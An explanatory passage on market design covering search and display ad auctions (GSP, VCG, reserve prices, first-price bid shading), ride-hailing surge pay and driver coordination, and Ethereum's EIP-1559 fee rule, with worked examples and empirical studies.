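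If Ana, Ben and Cleo bid their true values, Ana pays $4 a click, or $800 an hour, and Ben pays $2 a click, or $200 an hour. Nobody gains by changing their bid, so truthful bidding is an equilibrium in this case.

Suppose the lower position brings 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. If all three bid truthfully, Ana earns 200 × (10 − 4) = $1,200. If she bids $3, she drops to the lower position, pays Cleo's $2 a click and earns 199 × (10 − 2) = $1,592. She gives up one click and pays half as much for each of the others. Google's advertising material referred to Vickrey, the economist who showed why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction, but his result does not hold when there is more than one position.

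Under VCG, Ana would have no reason to bid less. If she took the top position, Ben would lose one click worth $4 and Cleo would lose 199 clicks worth $398 in total, so Ana would pay $402 and make a profit of $1,598. In the lower position, her profit would be $1,592.

Edelman and colleagues suggest several reasons why search engines kept the generalised second-price rule. VCG is hard to explain to advertisers, and nobody knew how it would affect revenue. It also charges less for the same bids, so a search engine that switched would earn less until advertisers bid more.

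### Narrowing down the equilibria

In the review marketplace from the introduction, game theory gave two forecasts and no way to choose between them. The problem is worse here because, with 200 and 100 clicks, all four sets of bids in the table are equilibria.

| Ana's bid | Ben's bid | Cleo's bid | Who gets the top position | Search engine's revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4 | $2 | Ana | $1,000 |
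| $10 | $3 | $2 | Ana | $800 |
| $10 | $2 | $0 | Ana | $400 |
| $2 | $6 | $0 | Ben | $400 |

In the last row, Ben bids more than a click is worth to him, but he pays only Ana's bid of $2 a click. Ana doesn't outbid him because she would have to pay $6 a click for the top position, and she currently gets 100 clicks an hour for free.

Edelman and colleagues narrowed the set of equilibria by asking which bids would last if advertisers could keep adjusting them. An advertiser can raise their bid to just below the one above, which makes the rival above pay more but doesn't change what the advertiser pays. The worst the rival can do in return is to bid just below the advertiser, so that the two swap places. If the advertiser would welcome the swap, they will raise their bid and the old bids will not last. An equilibrium is "locally envy-free" if no advertiser would rather have the position above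 at the price its holder is paying.

The third row fails this test because Cleo would rather have Ben's 100 free clicks, and the fourth fails because Ana would rather have the top position at $2 a click. The first two rows pass. In the second row, Ana and Ben pay the same as under VCG, $600 and $200. Edelman and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with VCG payments always exists and that no other locally envy-free equilibrium earns the search engine less. Their forecast therefore sets a minimum for revenue, $800 an hour in the example.

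To get a single forecast, they also imagine an auction in which the price rises steadily and each advertiser decides when to drop out. This auction has only one equilibrium of a natural kind, and payments there are again the same as under VCG. Cleo drops out at $2 and Ben at $3, the price at which the two positions are equally good for him. Under Overture's rule, he stopped raising his bid at nearly the same price.

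The evidence on this forecast was mixed. Hal Varian, an economist who studied Google's auction data, reported that locally envy-free equilibria described prices there "reasonably accurately". But the bids do not seem to have settled. In March and April 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes. The median time before another ad replaced it was 14 minutes on both sites. On Yahoo, two websites about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, took turns at the top every 7 to 21 minutes, while Travelocity held the top spot for "car rent" throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky could not see the bids and could not rule out technical causes, but they thought it unlikely that the value of a click changed every quarter of an hour. The equilibrium may describe typical prices well even if individual advertisers keep changing their bids.

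### Testing reserve prices at Yahoo

The theory also gives advice on the reserve price, the minimum an advertiser must pay for a click. A higher reserve price raises what some advertisers pay and drives others away. If bidders draw their values from the same distribution, where F(r) is the share of values below r and f(r) is the density of values at r, revenue is highest when

r = (1 − F(r)) / f(r)

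If bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, the best reserve price is $0.50. *Optimal Auction Design and Equilibrium Selection in Sponsored Search Auctions* (Edelman and Schwarz, 2010) shows that the best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders or on how quickly clicks fall off from one position to the next.

How much a reserve price adds to revenue depends on the number of bidders and on what is being sold. If bidders' values are evenly spread and there is a single object, the best reserve price raises revenue by 25% with two bidders but by only 0.3% with six. The gain is far larger for search ads, because most bidders get some position and have little reason to compete hard for a better one. If each position gets 70% of the clicks of the one above, the gain with six bidders is 45%.

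*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) reports a field experiment in which Yahoo tested this advice on 461,648 keywords in 2008. The reserve price had been 10 cents for every keyword. Yahoo used past bids to estimate the distribution of advertisers' values for each keyword, assuming that advertisers played the equilibrium of the rising-price auction, and then calculated the best reserve price. The median calculated price was 20 cents, and a tenth of the keywords had calculated prices of 72 cents or more. As a precaution, Yahoo moved the reserve only about halfway from 10 cents to the calculated price. It left 5% of the keywords, chosen at random, at the old price for comparison.

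After the change, each results page showed almost one ad fewer on average, and revenue per keyword rose by about 13% compared with the control group. This figure was unreliable because search volumes changed a great deal over the same months, partly because of the Beijing Olympics. Leaving out a single control keyword reduced the estimate to about 8%. Ostrovsky and Schwarz found a highly statistically significant gain of 2.7% when they held the number of searches constant.

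| Keywords | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| All | +2.7% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | −2.2% |
| At least 10 searches a day | +3.3% |
| Calculated reserve price below 20 cents | −9.2% |
| Calculated reserve price of 20 cents or more | +3.8% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | about +2.5% |

As the theory predicted, revenue rose, and it rose most where there were few advertisers. The theory's predictions were poor for keywords whose reserve price needed only a small change. One reason may be that Yahoo gave ads with high quality scores a discount on the reserve price. If the reserve price for a keyword rose from 10 to 12 cents, the ads with the highest scores could end up with a minimum below the old 10 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suspect that advertisers don't monitor their bids on rarely searched keywords closely enough for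 the theory to apply. These results come from a 2009 working paper, and the version published in 2023 also concludes that revenue rose substantially.

### Why display ads went the other way

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, an ad exchange auctions that space within milliseconds. Companies called demand-side platforms bid on behalf of advertisers. Each showing of an ad is called an impression, and each impression has its own auction.

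Exchanges used second-price auctions at first, and the difference between the highest and second-highest bids was sometimes as much as 70%. Sellers tried to capture some of that difference with minimum prices that changed from moment to moment. Suppose Ana bids $10 and Ben bids $4. Ana should pay $4, but if the seller can look at the bids and then set a minimum of $9.90, she pays $9.90. Advertisers suspected that this was happening. Truthful bidding is safe in a second-price auction only if the seller doesn't use the bid against the bidder, and advertisers couldn't check whether sellers did. In a first-price auction, advertisers know exactly what they will pay if they win.

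*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) describes this history. Bidding cycles like those at Overture were probably less of a threat in display advertising, because a display bidder faces a new auction for each impression and has no standing rival bid to beat by a cent.

### How much bidders should shade

How far bidders should shade their bids in a first-price auction depends on the competition. Suppose there are n bidders, each of whom draws a value at random from the range between $0 and $10, with all amounts equally likely. Suppose also that everybody except Ana bids a fraction k of their value. If Ana bids b, she beats a rival whose value is below b/k, and her chance of beating all n − 1 rivals is proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. If the ad is worth v to her, her expected profit is therefore proportional to

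(v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹

A higher bid wins more often but earns less per win. The two effects balance when (n − 1)(v − b) = b, which gives

b = v × (n − 1)/n

The best bid doesn't depend on the fraction k. If all n bidders bid (n − 1)/n of their value, nobody can do better by bidding anything else, so this is an equilibrium. With two bidders, each bids half of their value, and with ten, each bids 90%.

By revenue equivalence, the seller earns the same on average from this auction as from a second-price auction with truthful bids. Revenue equivalence assumes that each bidder knows their own value, that these values are independent draws from the same distribution, and that bidders care only about average profit. It also assumes that the bidder with the highest value wins and that a bidder with the lowest possible value expects to gain nothing. The table shows average revenue per auction in the example,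 including the case where bidders keep bidding their true values after a switch to first-price auctions.

| Number of bidders | Revenue under either rule, in equilibrium | First-price revenue if nobody shades | Temporary gain for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 100% |
| 3 | $5.00 | $7.50 | 50% |
| 5 | $6.67 | $8.33 | 25% |
| 10 | $8.18 | $9.09 | 11% |

Prices would stay about the same if all bidders found the new equilibrium at once, but would jump and then fall back if they learned slowly.

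### Four switches on one exchange

Goke and colleagues studied an exchange run by Xandr, formerly AppNexus, on which groups of websites switched to first-price auctions at four different times. For each switch, they compared prices on the websites that changed with prices on websites that hadn't. One comparison assumed that, without the switch, prices in both groups would have moved in parallel. The other gave more weight to websites whose earlier prices had moved like those of the group that switched.

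| Websites that switched | Date | Initial price rise, simple comparison | Initial price rise, weighted comparison | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 sites of a global company | September 2017 | 73% | 43% | Prices were still higher when the comparison sites also switched, in February 2018 |
| 44 sites of a European media company | September 2019 | 34% | 25% | The rise had mostly or entirely faded after about ten weeks |
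| 15 sites of another European media company | April 2020 | 41% | 25% | The rise had mostly or entirely faded after three to four months |
| One further European site | June 2020 | 63% | Not significant | In the simple comparison, the rise faded within about a month |

The simple model predicts rises of this size when there are two to five bidders and none of them shade their bids. In the April 2020 case, prices fell, rose again, then fell and stayed down. For the September 2019 switch, some versions of the analysis show prices rising again after ten weeks. Goke and colleagues have no clear explanation for that second increase.

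They conclude that some bidders shaded too little at first and then learned. The websites had told the demand-side platforms about the change in advance, and every bid request stated the type of auction. Advertisers who used Xandr's own bidding software saw smaller price increases than other bidders in three of the four switches, perhaps because the software was better at shading. Bidder size made no consistent difference.

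Fixed advertising budgets are another possible explanation. If advertisers spend the same amount on fewer impressions, the average price rises without anyone making a mistake. But the number of impressions sold clearly fell in only one of the four cases, the September 2019 switch, and total spending fell there too.

Goke and colleagues find it remarkable that prices returned to about their old level, because display advertising doesn't meet the conditions for revenue equivalence. For example, some bidders know much more than others about the person who will see the ad, so their values don't come from the same distribution. The data also cover only impressions that sold, whereas the theorem is about average revenue from all auctions, including those in which nobody meets the reserve price.

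### Did the bidders really learn?

*Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) studies another exchange, which switched to first-price auctions in early 2019. It compares a large American website with foreign websites of the same publisher that switched later. Prices rose, then returned to their old level after about five weeks, much as in the later switches on Xandr.

They could also see individual bids, which Goke and colleagues could not. They followed 19 million bids by four large demand-side platforms on 11 ads that ran throughout the four months they studied. On average, bids fell by only about 5%, but the price the bidders paid per thousand impressions rose by about 35%.

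To judge whether bidders had shaded enough, Alcobendas and Zeithammer asked how valuable an impression would have to be to justify each bid. Suppose a bid of $5 wins half the time and a bid of $4 would win 45% of the time. The higher bid makes sense only if

0.50 × (v − 5) > 0.45 × (v − 4)

which means that v must be above $14. If the same platform had bid $8 for such impressions under the second-price rule, where it should have bid its true value, it is now bidding too much. In the actual data, the bids implied values at least 30% higher on average than before the switch. About three quarters of the ads still had bids that were too high after three months, and the average showed no sign of improvement.

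So the forecast that prices would fall back was right, but these bidders cannot have caused the fall. Alcobendas and Zeithammer suggest that the same platforms may have shaded properly on new ads, or that other bidders adjusted their bids or bought elsewhere. In the first two months, the 11 ads won more than twice as many impressions as before, which would make sense if competitors were withdrawing. Lack of skill doesn't seem to explain the insufficient shading, since the same platform could shade enough on one ad and far too little on another. The researchers think the platforms may have neglected their long-running ads. They stress that these ads are not typical, as most ads run for a much shorter time.

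Both studies make short trials of a new rule look risky. A website that tried first-price auctions for a month would have seen its prices jump and might have wrongly expected the increase to last. Ethereum users had to make similar guesses about their rivals when they bid in first-price auctions for space in a block.

### Bidders with a target return

The models so far assume that a bidder wants the largest profit from each auction. Many advertisers instead give bidding software a target, such as at least $4 of sales for every dollar spent on ads, and tell it to win as many sales as it can while meeting that target. Some of the models' predictions fail for such software, as a small example shows.

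Ana and Ben both want the same two ad slots. Each slot is worth $10 to Ana. The first is worth $4 to Ben and the second $14. If both care about profit and bid truthfully in second-price auctions, Ana wins the first slot for $4 and Ben wins the second for $10, so the seller earns $14. First-price auctions would bring in about the same if Ana and Ben knew each other's values.

Now suppose that both use software that wins as much total value as possible without spending more than that value. The software bids the same multiple of the value on every ad. With second-price auctions, if Ben's software bids his true values, Ana's can win both ads for $18, which is less than the $20 they are worth to her. It has to bid more than $14 for an ad worth $10, but the bargain on the other ad makes up for the loss. Truthful bidding is therefore no longer the best choice. If Ben's software bids more than about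 1.11 times his values, both ads would cost Ana more than $20, so she can win only the first. There are many equilibria in which each of them wins one ad, and the seller can earn anything from about $13.50 to $24.

This kind of software has an easier task in first-price auctions, because a bidder who bids a given multiple of their value pays that multiple for every ad they win. The highest multiple that is sure to meet the target is therefore 1, whatever the rival does. Ana pays $10 for the first ad and Ben pays $14 for the second, so the seller earns $24.

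These bidders need to guess what their rivals will do in the second-price auction but not in the first-price auction, which is the reverse of the usual case. Revenue equivalence also fails. But these results depend on the software's limits. If Ana's software could choose a different multiple for each ad, it could win the first for a little over $4 under either rule, and shading would again be profitable.

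Real bidders may also have other goals. *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions* describes a field experiment at a large publisher in which reserve prices raised revenue by 35% compared with no reserve price. It also reports evidence that advertisers need a minimum number of impressions to reach enough people, so they may accept a price that looks too high for any single impression.

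Another approach is to model bidders as programs that learn, as some economists do for sellers who set prices on online marketplaces. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) does this for both auction formats, whereas in standard models, bidders work out their equilibrium strategies in advance.

How to interpret the evidence on shading also depends on the bidders' goals. Alcobendas and Zeithammer assume in their test that bidders wanted the most profit from each auction and bid their values before the switch, and they left out one large bidder because it might have had other aims. If some of the remaining bidders pursued a target return, they may have bid more than their values before the switch, and the bids that looked too high afterwards may have been what their advertisers had asked for.

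## Ride-hailing: how drivers respond to fares and surge pay

Unlike advertisers in an auction, drivers for Uber and Lyft cannot name a price. The company sets the fare and keeps a share of it. When an area has too few drivers for the number of requests, the company temporarily raises fares there, which is called surge pricing. Drivers decide which trips to accept and how many hours to work, and economists have mostly used different models to study these two decisions.

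### Why drivers turn down short trips during a surge

For years Uber paid surge as a multiplier. At "2x", a trip that started in the surge area paid double the usual rate for its whole length, even if the surge ended on the way. In *Driver Surge Pricing*, Garg and Nazerzadeh (2021) study whether a driver maximizing long-run earnings would accept every request under such a rule. Nazerzadeh worked at both Uber and a university, and Uber drew on the paper's theory when it redesigned surge pay.

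If drivers always earn the same for every minute with a passenger, they have no reason to turn down trips. A long trip postpones the next unpaid wait, but a driver who holds out for one waits longer now and loses at least as much as the long trip would gain them.

A surge changes this because it is temporary. In the following example, a driver normally earns 50 cents a minute, and a surge with 10 minutes left has doubled the rate to $1. The app offers a 10-minute trip. If the driver refuses, another request comes 5 minutes later, equally likely to be for 10 minutes or 40. After the surge, the driver again waits 5 minutes for a trip, at the normal rate. The table shows earnings over the next 45 minutes. In the right-hand column, a flat bonus of $12.50 per surge trip replaces the multiplier. The bonus costs the company the same on average, since doubling the rate adds $5 to a 10-minute trip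 and $20 to a 40-minute one.

| | Double rate | Flat $12.50 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the short trip | $25.00 | $32.50 |
| Refuse, and the next trip is long | $40.00 | $32.50 |
| Refuse, and the next trip is short | $22.50 | $30.00 |
| Refuse, on average | $31.25 | $31.25 |

Under the multiplier, refusing is worth $6.25 more on average, because a driver who gets the 40-minute trip earns $1 a minute for the whole trip, even though the surge ends after the first five minutes. Under the flat bonus, short and long trips earn the same bonus, so refusing loses $1.25.

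Outside a surge, the incentive is reversed. A driver on a long trip at 50 cents a minute can't take surge trips if a surge begins, so drivers can gain by refusing long trips and staying available.

Garg and Nazerzadeh derive a payment rule that removes both incentives, provided that surges are not too much more lucrative than normal times:

pay = m × trip length + z × q

Here m and z are amounts the company sets separately for surge and normal periods, and q is the chance that a trip starting in a surge ends in a normal period. If surges last 15 minutes on average and the gaps between them an hour, q is 45% for a 10-minute trip, 65% for 20 minutes, 77% for 40 minutes and 79% for an hour. Because q levels off, the second term is nearly a fixed sum for longer trips, so a flat bonus comes close to the ideal rule.

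A flat surge bonus overpays very short trips and underpays long ones, and drivers may refuse medium-length trips if the bonus doesn't make up for missing another surge trip. In Garg and Nazerzadeh's calculations, the flat bonus does best when surges are short and rare, while a multiplier does better when a surge lasts for most of the day. If surges pay far more than normal times, no payment rule can persuade drivers to accept every trip before a surge, because they would rather wait for it.

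The model has a single driver, who sees the length of each trip and can refuse it without penalty. At the time, many drivers couldn't see the destination until they picked up the rider, so some phoned ahead to ask or cancelled at the kerb.

### A test on trips in Austin

To see whether the incentive existed in practice, Garg and Nazerzadeh used records from RideAustin, a nonprofit ride-hailing company in Texas that paid surge as a multiplier. The data cover 503,383 trips by 3,811 drivers between February and April 2017, and about 30% of the trips had surge pricing.

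For each trip, they looked for another driver who had just finished a trip nearby and was still free. They then compared what the two drivers earned over the next 90 minutes. If the driver who took the trip earned no more than the one who didn't, the trip was not worth taking.

Long trips became more valuable as the surge multiplier rose, but short ones did not. Even at high multipliers, drivers would often have earned more by refusing a short trip. The researchers then recalculated every fare with a flat bonus, keeping the total payout at each surge level the same. With the bonus, trips of all lengths became more valuable as the surge rose, and the value of short trips during high surges went up by about $15 an hour.

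No driver in Austin ever received the flat bonus, so the recalculation assumes that drivers would have behaved as they did under the multiplier. Lucas warned against this assumption. It is less risky here than usual because the question is whether drivers would have had a reason to change their behavior, and the calculation suggests that the flat bonus gives them less reason to refuse short trips.

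### What Uber adopted

By the time of the 2021 paper, Uber had begun to replace the multiplier with a flat dollar amount, adjusted for very long trips. The Rideshare Guy, a trade blog, reported that Uber then returned to the multiplier in California, but Uber's *Upcoming changes to the driver app* later listed a switch there from a multiplier to a dollar amount.

In many cities, Uber has since begun showing drivers a single fare for each trip before they accept it. According to The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), the fare depends on base fares, the estimated length and duration of the trip, demand at the destination and surge. Uber tells drivers in *More choice on trip requests* that fares are generally falling on long trips and rising on short ones, which shifts pay in the same direction as the move to a flat bonus did. But drivers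 can no longer work out the fare from fixed rates, so it is harder for them and for economists to predict how pay will respond.

In a simulation in *Strategic Designs for Online Platforms*, a doctoral dissertation, drivers accepted fewer requests the more they knew about each trip, because they screened out the less profitable ones. This gives the company a stronger reason to get the relative pay of short and long trips right before it shows drivers the destination.

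Explaining a platform's rules to drivers may make them more likely to accept its offers. A European Union directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decisions. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan, using a large language model instructed to maximise each driver's own net income. The platform offered idle drivers money to move to areas where it needed them. The simulated drivers declined about 80% of these offers when the rules were not explained and about 25% when they were. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when it sent drivers to places where it had just lost requests, but did not change its profit when it sent them where it forecast demand. The simulation shows how a driver might act on software advice, and human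 drivers may interpret the same rules differently.

### How many hours drivers work

Raising the general level of fares gives drivers a reason to work more and other people a reason to start driving. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, followed Uber in 36 US cities over 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its basic fares several times in every city, including large cuts in many in January 2015 and January 2016. Because the changes came at different times in different cities, the researchers could compare cities where the fare had just changed with cities where it hadn't.

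In the first week after a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings were about 6% higher. By the eighth week the gain was down to about 1%, and it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Over the whole period, the long-run effects of a 10% increase were as follows:

- Surge multipliers fell by about 2%, since fewer people wanted rides at the higher fare.
- Passengers spent about 2.5% fewer hours in cars.
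- The share of their working time that drivers spent with passengers fell by about 7%.
- Riders waited about 6% less for a car.
- Hourly earnings rose by 0.7%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Drivers' busy time fell much more than passengers' travel, so drivers must have worked more hours, nearly 5% more on these figures, and competed for fewer trips.

For example, suppose a driver earns $40 for each hour with a passenger and has a passenger half the time. The third column of the table shows what would happen if passengers responded to the higher fare but drivers' total hours stayed the same.

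| | Before the increase | Only the fare changes | Passengers respond, hours fixed | Passengers and drivers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour with a passenger | $40.00 | $44.00 | $43.12 | $43.12 |
| Share of time with a passenger | 50% | 50% | 48.75% | 46.5% |
| Hourly earnings | $20.00 | $22.00 | $21.02 | $20.05 |

Drivers compare Uber with other uses of their time, and they keep adding hours as long as Uber pays better than before. The extra hours leave all drivers idle for longer, until the raise is nearly gone. A model with a fixed number of drivers and fixed hours leaves out this response, so it would forecast a lasting raise of about 5%. The exact size is uncertain because, with fewer free cars, riders would wait longer and demand would fall a little more.

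Uber itself seems to have ignored this response. Hall and colleagues cite press reports about leaked company spreadsheets that calculated how many more trips drivers would need after a fare cut to earn as much as before. As described, the spreadsheets did not account for changes in supply or demand. After a cut, some drivers work less, and those who remain are busier.

Drivers gain something from a fare increase, since they would be unlikely to choose to work more hours otherwise. Riders got shorter waits but took fewer trips, and Hall and colleagues conclude that fare increases probably left them worse off.

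Uber chose when and where to change fares, which could bias the results. It seems to have picked cities mainly by how busy their drivers were. The researchers found no sign that earnings in those cities had been moving differently before the fare changes, and the results were similar for increases and cuts. Hall and Knoepfle were Uber employees and shareholders, but the research contract gave nobody the right to review the manuscript before publication.

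Earnings return to their old level only if drivers are free to work as much as they like. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulates two platforms under minimum-pay rules of different strengths. With open access, 166 drivers were active under a moderate rule and 175 under a strong one. When the platforms admitted only their most regular drivers, 65 were active under either rule. A city setting minimum pay would therefore need to forecast both how many drivers will want to work and whether platforms will limit access.

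Averages can also hide large differences between drivers. Tang reports in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* that after a platform introduced surge pricing, full-time drivers worked 2% fewer hours and earned 7.8% less a week, while part-time drivers worked 17% more hours and earned 21.3% more.

### Lyft's earnings guarantee

In February 2024 Lyft promised drivers in some large US markets at least 70% of what their passengers paid each week, after taxes and other outside fees. If a driver's share was lower, Lyft paid the difference. It also began to show drivers what the passenger paid and what Lyft kept on every trip. Other markets followed three months later. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026) used this staggered introduction to measure the effect in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, with data on more than 47 million rides in Los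 Angeles and two neighbouring markets.

The new terms applied in Los Angeles from the start, but not in neighbouring markets. Drivers from those markets joined the scheme as soon as they dropped off a passenger in Los Angeles, and then kept the new terms wherever they drove. Drivers who joined tended to be more active already, so simply comparing them with drivers who hadn't joined would have been misleading. Li and colleagues tried four comparisons, each dealing with this problem differently.

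| Comparison | Drivers | Weekly hours | Weekly trips | Earnings per active hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers in or near Los Angeles who had joined, and similar drivers who had not yet joined | 55,219 | +33% | +46% | +75% |
| Drivers just inside the Los Angeles border, and drivers just outside | 9,040 | +19% | +26% | +35% |
| The same drivers in the previous year | 5,055 | +22% | +33% | +67% |
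| The same drivers in the previous year, if they had previously worked only in Los Angeles | 1,335 | +9% | +13% | +18% |

All four estimates are positive, but the largest is nearly four times the smallest for hours and more than four times the smallest for earnings. The smallest estimates come from drivers who did not need to cross a border to join, so that comparison is the least likely to be biased by differences in who chose to join and when.

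The earnings figures seem to contradict Hall and colleagues, who found almost no lasting gain. Much of the difference probably comes from measurement. Lyft's data don't show when a driver was waiting for a request, so "active hours" cover only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. They leave out idle time between trips, which was the main reason Uber drivers' gains disappeared. The averages also count weeks when a driver didn't work as zero earnings, so they rise when more drivers work in a given week, even if hourly pay stays the same. If drivers in the scheme took trips from other Lyft drivers, the comparison would count that as part of the gain too.

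The effects were largest in the first weeks and then shrank. Li and colleagues attribute the early peak to novelty. Another possible reason is that drivers joined by completing a trip, so all of them were working in the week they joined. The study follows drivers for only 12 weeks after the introduction.

Lyft introduced the guarantee and the information together, and the researchers tried to separate their effects by looking at drivers who had earned more than 70% in every earlier week. These drivers had little to gain from the guarantee, yet their hours rose by 31%, compared with 42% for the others. This suggests that the information, or the reassurance of a minimum, led drivers to work more even when the guarantee was unlikely to raise their pay.

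Better-informed drivers also became slightly more selective. Their cancellations rose by 0.6%, and their passengers waited about 2% longer. The share of their trips that began in busy areas rose by 17%, and the share in peak hours by 7%. In the busiest areas, waiting times fell by about 3% overall because more drivers were there. After the change, the number of times riders opened the app rose by about 3% in Los Angeles relative to neighbouring markets.

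Drivers may have moved some of the extra hours from Uber. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who worked for several platforms responded more strongly, which fits this explanation. In that case, the effect would shrink if Uber copied the scheme. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay the researchers.

### Logging off together

Drivers can also try to change the price. In May 2019 a Washington television station filmed Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport who all turned off their apps about five minutes before a flight landed. The apparent shortage set off a surge of $10 to $19. "Then we turn our app on. Everyone will get the surge," one of them said. Youn and Theodorou (2019), in *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*, also quote Uber's reply that the practice was not widespread or allowed and that technical safeguards helped prevent it.

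Drivers had made similar plans before. Sophos News (2017) reported that researchers from Warwick and New York University had interviewed drivers in London and New York and found such plans on an online drivers' forum. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) covers 137 locations around the world and links unusual shortages of drivers to surge pricing. None of this shows how common the practice is. A sudden shortage can have innocent causes, and one of the forum researchers told ABC News that only Uber could identify the patterns with near certainty.

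In the model in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022), the platform gradually raises the price when it sees too few drivers and gradually lowers it when it sees too many. Drivers agree to log off when the price falls to one level and to return when it has risen to another. Yu, Ma and Wierman work out when this strategy can last and whom it benefits.

In one of their examples, converted into dollars, five potential riders arrive for every driver, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $25. All prices are net of the driver's costs for the trip. At $20, one rider in five orders, and supply matches demand. If all drivers instead log off whenever the price drops to $7.50 and return when it reaches $22.50, nobody gets a ride while the price climbs. While it falls, more and more riders order, so most trips take place at the lower prices. The average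 driver receives about $13 per trip, compared with $20 without the cycle, and waits longer for each trip.

Yet no driver can do better by being the only one to leave the scheme. A driver who returns early is the only one online, so the next rider will probably be far away, which means a long unpaid drive. A driver who logs off while the price is still falling has to wait through the rest of the cycle. The cycle is therefore an equilibrium, although drivers as a group lose by it despite coordinating openly. Pricing programs, by contrast, can end up charging high prices without any agreement.

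Yu and colleagues prove that every lasting cycle of this kind lowers drivers' total payoff if the market is dense enough. Yu's 2026 dissertation, *Platform Design under Uncertainty and Strategic Behavior*, restates this result. The result doesn't settle whether the Reagan drivers gained, because the model assumes riders arrive at a steady rate, whereas those drivers were waiting for a particular plane and could log off just before demand jumped. *Anomalous supply shortages* also uses a simple game, and finds that a group of drivers can benefit from coordinating under a broad range of demand conditions.

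As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose a minimum price, set where demand would be twice its normal level. In the example that is $15, at which two riders in five order instead of the usual one in five. If the price can't fall below $15, drivers have less to gain from waiting for the next peak.

*Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms* (2023) considers two other remedies. The platform can pay a bonus that makes it unprofitable for drivers to log off together. It can also stop drivers from logging back on for a time after they log off. A long enough pause removes the incentive to log off together at no direct cost to the platform, but it would also inconvenience drivers who only wanted a short break. Bai, Heese and Tripathy (2023), in *Hiding in plain sight*, instead study a platform that expects drivers to hide and sets fares and drivers' pay accordingly.

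## Ethereum: a fee rule analysed before it was adopted

Uber and Lyft can change a fare whenever they like, but no company sets prices on Ethereum. Ethereum is a public record of accounts and programs that thousands of independently run computers maintain together. Anyone can submit a transaction, such as a payment or a trade on an exchange that runs as an Ethereum program. Block producers gather pending transactions into blocks, and a new block joins the record every 12 or 13 seconds. Until September 2022, the producers were miners, who competed to solve computing puzzles for the right to add a block. Since then, the software has picked producers by lottery from people who have deposited at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency.

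Space in a block is limited because every computer on the network has to process each block. Ethereum measures this work in units called gas. A simple payment takes 21,000 units, and a trade takes more. In mid-2021 a block could hold 15 million units, enough for about 700 simple payments. When more transactions are waiting than fit, users compete by offering higher fees per unit of gas, quoted in gwei, or billionths of an ether. At 100 gwei per unit and $600 per ether, the fee for a simple payment is $1.26.

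### From a first-price auction to a base fee

Until August 2021, users bid a fee per unit of gas in a first-price auction. Each block's producer kept the fees and usually filled the block with the transactions that had the highest bids. Users had to guess one another's bids, and they regularly overpaid.

On 5 August 2021 Ethereum switched to EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559). Under this rule, the software sets a base fee per unit of gas for each block, which users must pay for every transaction in the block. The software destroys this money, which benefits everyone who holds ether by making the rest scarcer. Users can add a tip, which goes to the producer, and they state the most they are willing to pay in total per unit of gas. If the base fee is 100 gwei, a user with a tip of 4 and a maximum of 200 pays 104. A user with a tip of 10 and a maximum of 105 pays 105, and the producer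 gets 5.

The rule also doubled the largest possible block to 30 million units and made the old limit of 15 million the target. The base fee depends on how full the previous block was:

next base fee = base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target)

A full block uses twice the target, so it raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty block lowers the fee by the same percentage. Ten full blocks in a row multiply the base fee by 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2, in a little over two minutes.

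### The forecasts of December 2020

Eight months before the switch, Tim Roughgarden, a computer scientist at Columbia University, published an analysis of the proposal, *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020). He argued that users should not expect the lower fees many hoped for, because fees are high when people want more space than the blocks have. If fees dropped below the level at which demand just fills the blocks, some of the users left out would offer more, and fees would rise again.

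He did expect the new rule to soften short bursts of demand, because a larger block can absorb some of the excess. In his example, demand doubles for six blocks and then falls back. The target block size is 12.5 million units of gas, the block limit when he wrote.

| Block | Demand | Fee that would clear the market with fixed-size blocks | Base fee under the new rule | Gas used under the new rule |
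|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 33.3 gwei | 33.3 gwei | 12.5 million |
| 2 | double | 116.7 gwei | 33.3 gwei | 25.0 million |
| 3 | double | 116.7 gwei | 37.5 gwei | 24.4 million |
| 5 | double | 116.7 gwei | 46.7 gwei | 23.0 million |
| 7 | double | 116.7 gwei | 56.6 gwei | 21.5 million |
| 8 | normal | 33.3 gwei | 61.7 gwei | 10.4 million |

The base fee peaks at about half of what users would otherwise have paid. But when demand returns to normal, the fee is still too high, so blocks stay partly empty until it falls.

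### Three tests for a fee rule

Roughgarden judged fee rules by whether users, producers, or the two together could profit from departing from the intended behaviour.

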